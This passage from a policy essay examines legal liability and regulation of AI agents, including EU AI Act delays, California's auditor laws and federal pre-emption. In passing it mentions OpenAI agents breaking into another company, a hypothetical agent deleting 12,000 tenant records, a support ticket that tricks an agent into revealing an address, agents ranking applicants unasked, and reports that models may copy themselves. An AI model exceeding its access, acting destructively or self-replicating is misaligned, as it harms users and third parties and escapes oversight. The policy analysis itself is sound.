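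The result depends heavily on how Perplexity built its software. Ropes & Gray warn that the outcome might be different if the company's own servers contacted the website. That distinction is an awkward basis for a rule, because Ana's shopping agent would affect the marketplace in the same way whether it ran in her browser or in a data centre. Companies now have a legal reason to run their agents in the user's browser.

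If the company isn't responsible, the user may be. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, and the judges noted that their ruling doesn't affect this. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what claims Amazon could bring against users. He says people can't check the terms of every site their software visits, but also that Amazon made its wishes perfectly clear and website owners need some way to keep out hostile visitors.

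The ruling offers limited help in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents had no customer directing them, so a court couldn't attribute the access to a user. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to break into another company. Negligence looks like a better fit, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

### A deleted database and four companies

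A property manager in Lisbon uses an AI agent to maintain its records of 12,000 tenants. A software vendor built the agent on a large developer's model. The agent reaches the database through a connector from another firm, the toolmaker. An employee types "remove the duplicate tenants". The agent sends the connector a delete command but leaves out the condition that should limit it to duplicates. The connector treats a missing condition as an instruction to delete everything. The latest backup is nine days old, and rebuilding the records costs €60,000.

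| Whom the property manager could sue | What it would try to prove | Main evidence | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, for breach of contract or negligence | The agent should have asked before deleting thousands of records | Log of the agent's path, test results | Vendor |
| Toolmaker, for negligence | A missing condition should produce an error, not a mass deletion | The connector's code, earlier complaints | Toolmaker |
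| Model developer, for negligence | It knew that the model made this kind of mistake and didn't warn the vendor | Evaluations of the model, incident records | Model developer |

All three would reply that the property manager gave the agent permission to delete and kept poor backups. The evidence for both is in its own settings, so the property manager is the only company whose mistakes are easy to prove.

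The property manager's claim against the vendor is the simplest because they have a contract. But software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the past year's fees. At €500 a month, that would be €6,000, a tenth of the loss. The property manager has no contract with the model developer and perhaps none with the toolmaker, so it would have to sue them for negligence, where financial losses are hard to recover. The new directive doesn't help because the claimant is a company and the records are professional data.

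A court that found several parties at fault might divide the loss among them. If it put 20% of the blame on the property manager, the company could recover at most €48,000. With an even chance of winning, the claim would be worth €24,000. Lawyers and an expert who can read the logs could easily cost €40,000, so a sensible company wouldn't sue. The vendor and the toolmaker would then have little financial reason to change anything.

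The tenants are in a better position. EU data protection law treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. A tenant who suffers damage, for instance because the only record of her deposit is gone, can claim compensation from the property manager, which must prove that its security measures were appropriate. She doesn't need to know which company's software failed. But the property manager would then bear her loss as well as its own, even though it had the least influence on how the agent worked.

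A simple improvement would be to make the vendor liable to its customer for the whole system, including its tools. Contracts could not reduce this liability below a reasonable minimum. The vendor chose the model and the connector, and it can demand logs and compensation from their makers in its own contracts. Customers would know whom to sue, though they would pay somewhat more for agents.

### Can liability replace detailed rules?

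There is a serious argument for relying on liability instead of regulation. Legislators have to predict what agents will do, which they do badly, while a court can judge what has already happened. Liability also reaches companies that the frontier laws leave out, such as small developers, vendors and toolmakers, as well as everyday harms far below a billion dollars. A company that expects to pay for damage will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows its own product better than any official. Insurers would add pressure by charging careless companies more.

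The argument works well for moderate losses that a solvent company caused and a claimant can prove. It fails when the company can't pay. Imagine a start-up with €2 million in assets whose agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing €500 million in damage. The expected damage is

€500 million × 0.001 = €500,000 a year.

The start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected cost is only

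€2 million × 0.001 = €2,000 a year.

A safeguard that removed the risk for €50,000 a year would be worth €500,000 a year to society, but the start-up would lose money by buying it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance reduces it, because an insurer would have to cover the full €500 million and would probably insist on the safeguard. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for agents. They also rely on accidents happening independently, but a flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

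Some harms are too large for any company to compensate, and for these a power to block a release is more useful than a right to sue. A court can order a developer to pay the families of 50 victims, but no payment makes up for the deaths. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, even the richest developer could compensate only a small share of the victims. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent for a company that believes it must beat its competitors to survive.

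Harm is hard to prove, whether it is small or large. The customers who each lost $50 because of the complaints agent could bring a class action where the law allows one, but first somebody has to notice that the refusals were wrong and not just strict. A rejected applicant may also never learn that an agent ranked her.

Detailed rules can make such claims easier to win. If a company has a duty to keep logs, a claimant can ask for them. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence or as evidence of it. Under the EU's new directive, a court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. But the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. So for the directive's first year or so, people injured by such a system will be able to use the directive,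 but not the rules that would have made a defect easiest to prove.

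## Keeping the rules current

The EU postponed those requirements shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The regulation that moved the date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The law firm Garrigues warned that day, in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, that many organisations would have to revisit their compliance plans.

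David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

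Legislators face both halves of the dilemma with shopping agents. Few people drafting a law in 2021 would have thought of a support ticket that tricks an agent into revealing someone's address. But as more shops build on the existing protocols for agent purchases, it becomes harder for legislators to require something different, such as a label that identifies visiting agents. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For a law on agents, that means deciding in advance who can change a rule and how quickly.

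### Eighty months from proposal to duty

The Commission proposed the AI Act before agents were in wide use, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | New start for hiring agents and other Annex III uses | 80 |
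| August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products | 88 |

Negotiation took half of the 80 months. The other 40 came after the Act became law. Legislators had planned 24 of those as time to prepare, and they added the remaining 16 in July 2026.

AI developers work much faster. Claude Mythos 5, which METR evaluated in June 2026, had a successor by November. If the length of task that agents can complete kept doubling every four months, as in METR's earlier results, it would double four times in the 16 extra months. An agent that could complete a one-day task in August 2026 could complete a 16-day task by December 2027. New kinds of risk also appear in the meantime. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from October 2026 that AI models may be capable of copying themselves without access to a data centre.

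A statute doesn't have to change with every model. A duty to keep logs will be as useful for next year's agents as for this year's. The parts that go out of date are the specifics, such as a list of high-risk uses, a computing threshold or a test for resistance to prompt injection.

### How late standards moved the deadline

The AI Act's high-risk duties are broad, and technical standards are supposed to give engineers something more exact to build to. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee of experts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that they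 comply.

According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month companies were due to start complying, so even standards that met the new deadline would have left companies no time to build to them. The projected delivery date was later still.

A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up this process. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the vote if the enquiry went well, and leave any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary.

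CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on quality management, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). That was 38 months after the request and three weeks before the old deadline. The Estonian standards body EVS describes it as one of the first building blocks and lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the other areas that standards will cover. Those areas matter more for agents, because a company with good quality management can still sell an agent whose logs omit much of what it did.

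Skipping the vote saves time but also reduces scrutiny. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, records that a complainant had already questioned the Commission in January 2025 about the committee's mix of experts and the transparency rules for the two organisations.

In the recitals that explain the Omnibus, the European Union gives the late standards and the late creation of national authorities as main reasons for the postponement. It argues that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the aim is to make sure companies have the standards before the duties begin.

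The postponement was defensible, but it let a technical committee's timetable decide when a public law took effect. Companies help to write standards, and some of them gain from a delay. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose, but legislators shouldn't give companies a reason to. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself as a fallback when standards fail to appear, but those were late too. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin with or without the standards, unless legislators postpone them again.

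The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for older products. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This works well for a lift, but an agent's vendor may replace the underlying model, add a tool or rewrite the instructions every few weeks, and the recital doesn't specify which of these would count as a significant change. A vendor might even delay a safety improvement to stay exempt. The Commission could resolve this by treating a new model or a new type of tool as a significant change.

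The Omnibus itself, at least, passed quickly. The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In those eight months, legislators also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, a problem that had become widespread since the Act passed. So the EU can amend a statute in well under a year when enough governments agree.

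### Updating a rule without a new statute

Legislators can also arrange for somebody else to keep a rule up to date.

| Device | Who changes the rule | A real case | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated rule-making | The Commission | It must specify by 2 August 2027 where other product laws make AI Act duties unnecessary | The European Parliament and the Council, either of which can object |
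| Technical standards | CEN and CENELEC | Requested in May 2023, quality management standard adopted in July 2026 | The Commission |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with industry and others | The general-purpose AI code, published 11 months after the Act entered into force | The Commission, which assesses whether the code is adequate |
| Yearly review | California's legislature, on a department's advice | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The governor, who can veto the change |
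| Expiry date | Nobody; the rule lapses unless legislators renew it | A temporary power for product assessors, from July 2026 to January 2028 | Legislators, if they vote on renewal |
| Supervised trial | Regulators, once they have seen the results | EU-level trials, which the Omnibus made possible in July 2026 | The AI Office and data protection authorities |
| Private assessors | The assessors, within criteria set by the state | SB 813, signed in September 2026, with criteria due by January 2028 | A California state agency |

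EU law limits delegated rule-making to the "non-essential elements" of a statute. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III this way, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add a new kind of hiring agent, but not coding agents that can wipe a company's servers, unless the servers ran something like a power grid.

Codes of practice have been the EU's fastest tool so far, partly because they bind only the companies that sign. The Omnibus weakened them by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and don't give a presumption of conformity.

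A yearly review keeps a law under discussion but may not change it. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53 every year, based on technological developments, international standards and advice from interested parties. The legislature then has to pass them. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made in the spring would take at least eight months to become binding, and it could fail to become law at all.

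**Expiry dates** mean that anyone who wants to keep a rule has to act. In the Omnibus, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This power ends about six months before the duties for such products begin, so a body that wants to continue needs a full designation under the AI Act by then. Expiry works well for a power that its holders want to keep, but it is riskier for a duty that companies want to end, because they only have to prevent a vote on renewing it. A limit on agents' access to bank accounts could also lapse because a parliament didn't have time to renew it.

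**Supervised trials**, known in EU law as regulatory sandboxes, let a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision. (They are unrelated to the sealed-off computing environments of the same name.) Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can run one for the systems it supervises, and smaller companies get priority. Such a trial could answer some of the questions about agents that legislators can't answer without evidence from real use. For example, 20 employers could use a scheduling agent for three months while the regulator read its logs and counted how often it started to rank applicants without being asked. But participation is voluntary, so careless companies probably won't take part.

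A new rule also has to reach the agents already in use. If a legislature lowers the limit on unconfirmed refunds from €200 to €100, thousands of shops have to change a setting, and some will forget. With the legal context clause that Blycha and colleagues propose, the new limit would apply everywhere at once. An error in the official computer-readable text would also take effect everywhere at once, so someone would have to test each change before publishing it.

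### California's private assessors

Newsom signed both of California's bills on private assessors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a process for recognising good assessors, and AB 1405 regulates everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". To get this status, an assessor has to show expertise in AI risks and explain which tests it will use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing assessors, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. It must review its criteria "regularly", but the statute sets no interval.

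This division of labour lets assessors change their tests quickly when a new kind of agent appears, without waiting for the legislature or the agency. Once a year, they have to report their methods and any changes in their funding to both bodies. An assessor may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

But no developer has to use one. The statute expressly rules out making an assessment a condition of developing or operating an AI system in California. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the framework as voluntary.

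The bill started out much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the earlier versions. In one of them, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

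That presumption would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed it, so under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This is fairer to injured people, but developers now have little to gain from a demanding assessor. Demand may instead come from Illinois, where audits are compulsory and a Californian designation could become a way for auditors to show they are fit to carry them out.

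AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors. The same agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and that the agency can remove offenders from the register. This law was also softened before it passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Auditors who hope to work for a developer later therefore have a reason to be lenient with it.

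Virginia has ordered a legislative commission to study whether the state should recognise independent verification organisations, according to PolicyRisk. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) dates the governor's approval of the study to 8 April 2026.

### One national rule or many state experiments

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's argument that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The same complaint motivates the campaign for pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law.

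The White House has pressed for federal pre-emption of state AI laws since 2025, according to CSIS. In July 2025, America's AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the administration recommended a "light-touch" federal law that would override existing and future state laws. By then Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

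In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for consumers and businesses. Londoño argues that a federal framework could help both, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". In Londoño's view, experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

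OpenAI also wants a national standard but proposes a different route. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (July 2026) called this route "reverse federalism": states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. He listed three shared elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He also warned states against going much further and thought federal experts should handle highly technical reviews.

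By September Lehane was less worried about states doing too much. He wrote that matching state laws shouldn't freeze the requirements in place, and attributed OpenAI's change of mind on some California bills to a recent jump in what models can do. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, so the endorsement can't have done much to help them pass, but it still matters for the next state that considers such a bill.

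Anthropic's leaked draft bill also favours pre-emption, though the company has promised to clarify how much it would leave to the states.

CSIS argues in favor of state lawmaking, describing the states as test beds where stricter proposals have failed and more moderate ones have become law. It says Congress should learn from the results. The record supports this. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed in December, Illinois added a compulsory audit in July 2026, and California regulated the auditors that September. Congress passed no comparable law in that time. From 2028, other states will be able to see whether the Illinois audits find any problems.

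States have also tried to enforce the law where the federal government has not. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people about safety. A badly worded pre-emption clause could end cases like this one before a court examines the evidence.

A patchwork of state laws burdens some companies more than others. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a large developer can write one framework and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. A ten-person vendor selling a hiring agent in 50 states would struggle to comply if each state had its own rules on logs and notices. The argument for a single rule is therefore stronger for everyday agents than for frontier models, although most pre-emption proposals concern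 frontier models.

Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the two bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). If Congress passes a national law that displaces state laws, it should also give someone the power to raise the federal standard. Otherwise, neither the states nor anyone in Washington could update the rules. The House discussion draft from June would have partly addressed this problem by limiting its bar on state regulation of model development to three years.

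### The case for waiting

There is a respectable argument for doing less for now. Legislators who act early tend to regulate the technology that exists at the time, as they did with the AI Act. When Newsom vetoed a broader frontier bill in 2024, he said, according to Xinhua, that it would set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Companies also spend money complying with rules that turn out to be pointless, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. US officials made this argument to other G20 countries in September 2026, urging them to take a hands-off approach to AI.

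Opinions about which rules are sensible also change quickly. In an analysis covering developments up to June 2026, CSIS observed that the "kill switch" had lost support, since all the newer state bills had left it out. The AI Kill Switch Act revived it in July, after the Hugging Face incident. Supporters of waiting could argue that a law written in June would have omitted the kill switch. Opponents could reply that a July law would have been a reaction to one week's news, which is how countries without a considered law usually end up legislating.

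Governments that wait to legislate may still intervene against companies. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release. In June it settled on a voluntary scheme, then used export controls against Anthropic anyway. The company was restricted without the published standards or right of reply that a statute could have given it.

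Whether to wait depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive and how quickly a country can respond to it. Suppose an early, clumsy law costs companies €3 million a month in needless work but prevents €2 million a month in harm from a certain kind of agent. After *m* months, everyone can see what a good rule would look like. A country with the law amends it in eight months, as the EU did with the Omnibus, while a country without one needs 40 months to write it, as the EU did with the AI Act.

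Early law: 3 × (*m* + 8)

Waiting: 2 × (*m* + 40)

The two are equal when *m* is 56. If the evidence arrives within 56 months, the clumsy law is cheaper, even though it costs more each month than the harm it prevents. If the evidence takes longer, or if legislators never amend the law, waiting is cheaper. The money amounts are invented, and a country that hurried might legislate in less than 40 months. But the calculation shows why waiting has a cost, and why a legislature that is good at correcting its mistakes has more reason to act sooner.

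Lehane thinks the time has come, and writes that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". He speaks for a company that would rather have one set of national rules than many, but the point doesn't depend on his motives. Some rules are also easy to reverse. If a duty to report break-ins by agents proves useless, a legislature can repeal it, and companies will have lost little more than the time they spent on the reports. Such a duty is also one of the few ways to collect the evidence that supporters of delay are waiting for. The case for waiting is stronger for rules that companies would build expensive systems around, such as a compulsory format for agents' identifiers, because a wrong choice could last for decades.
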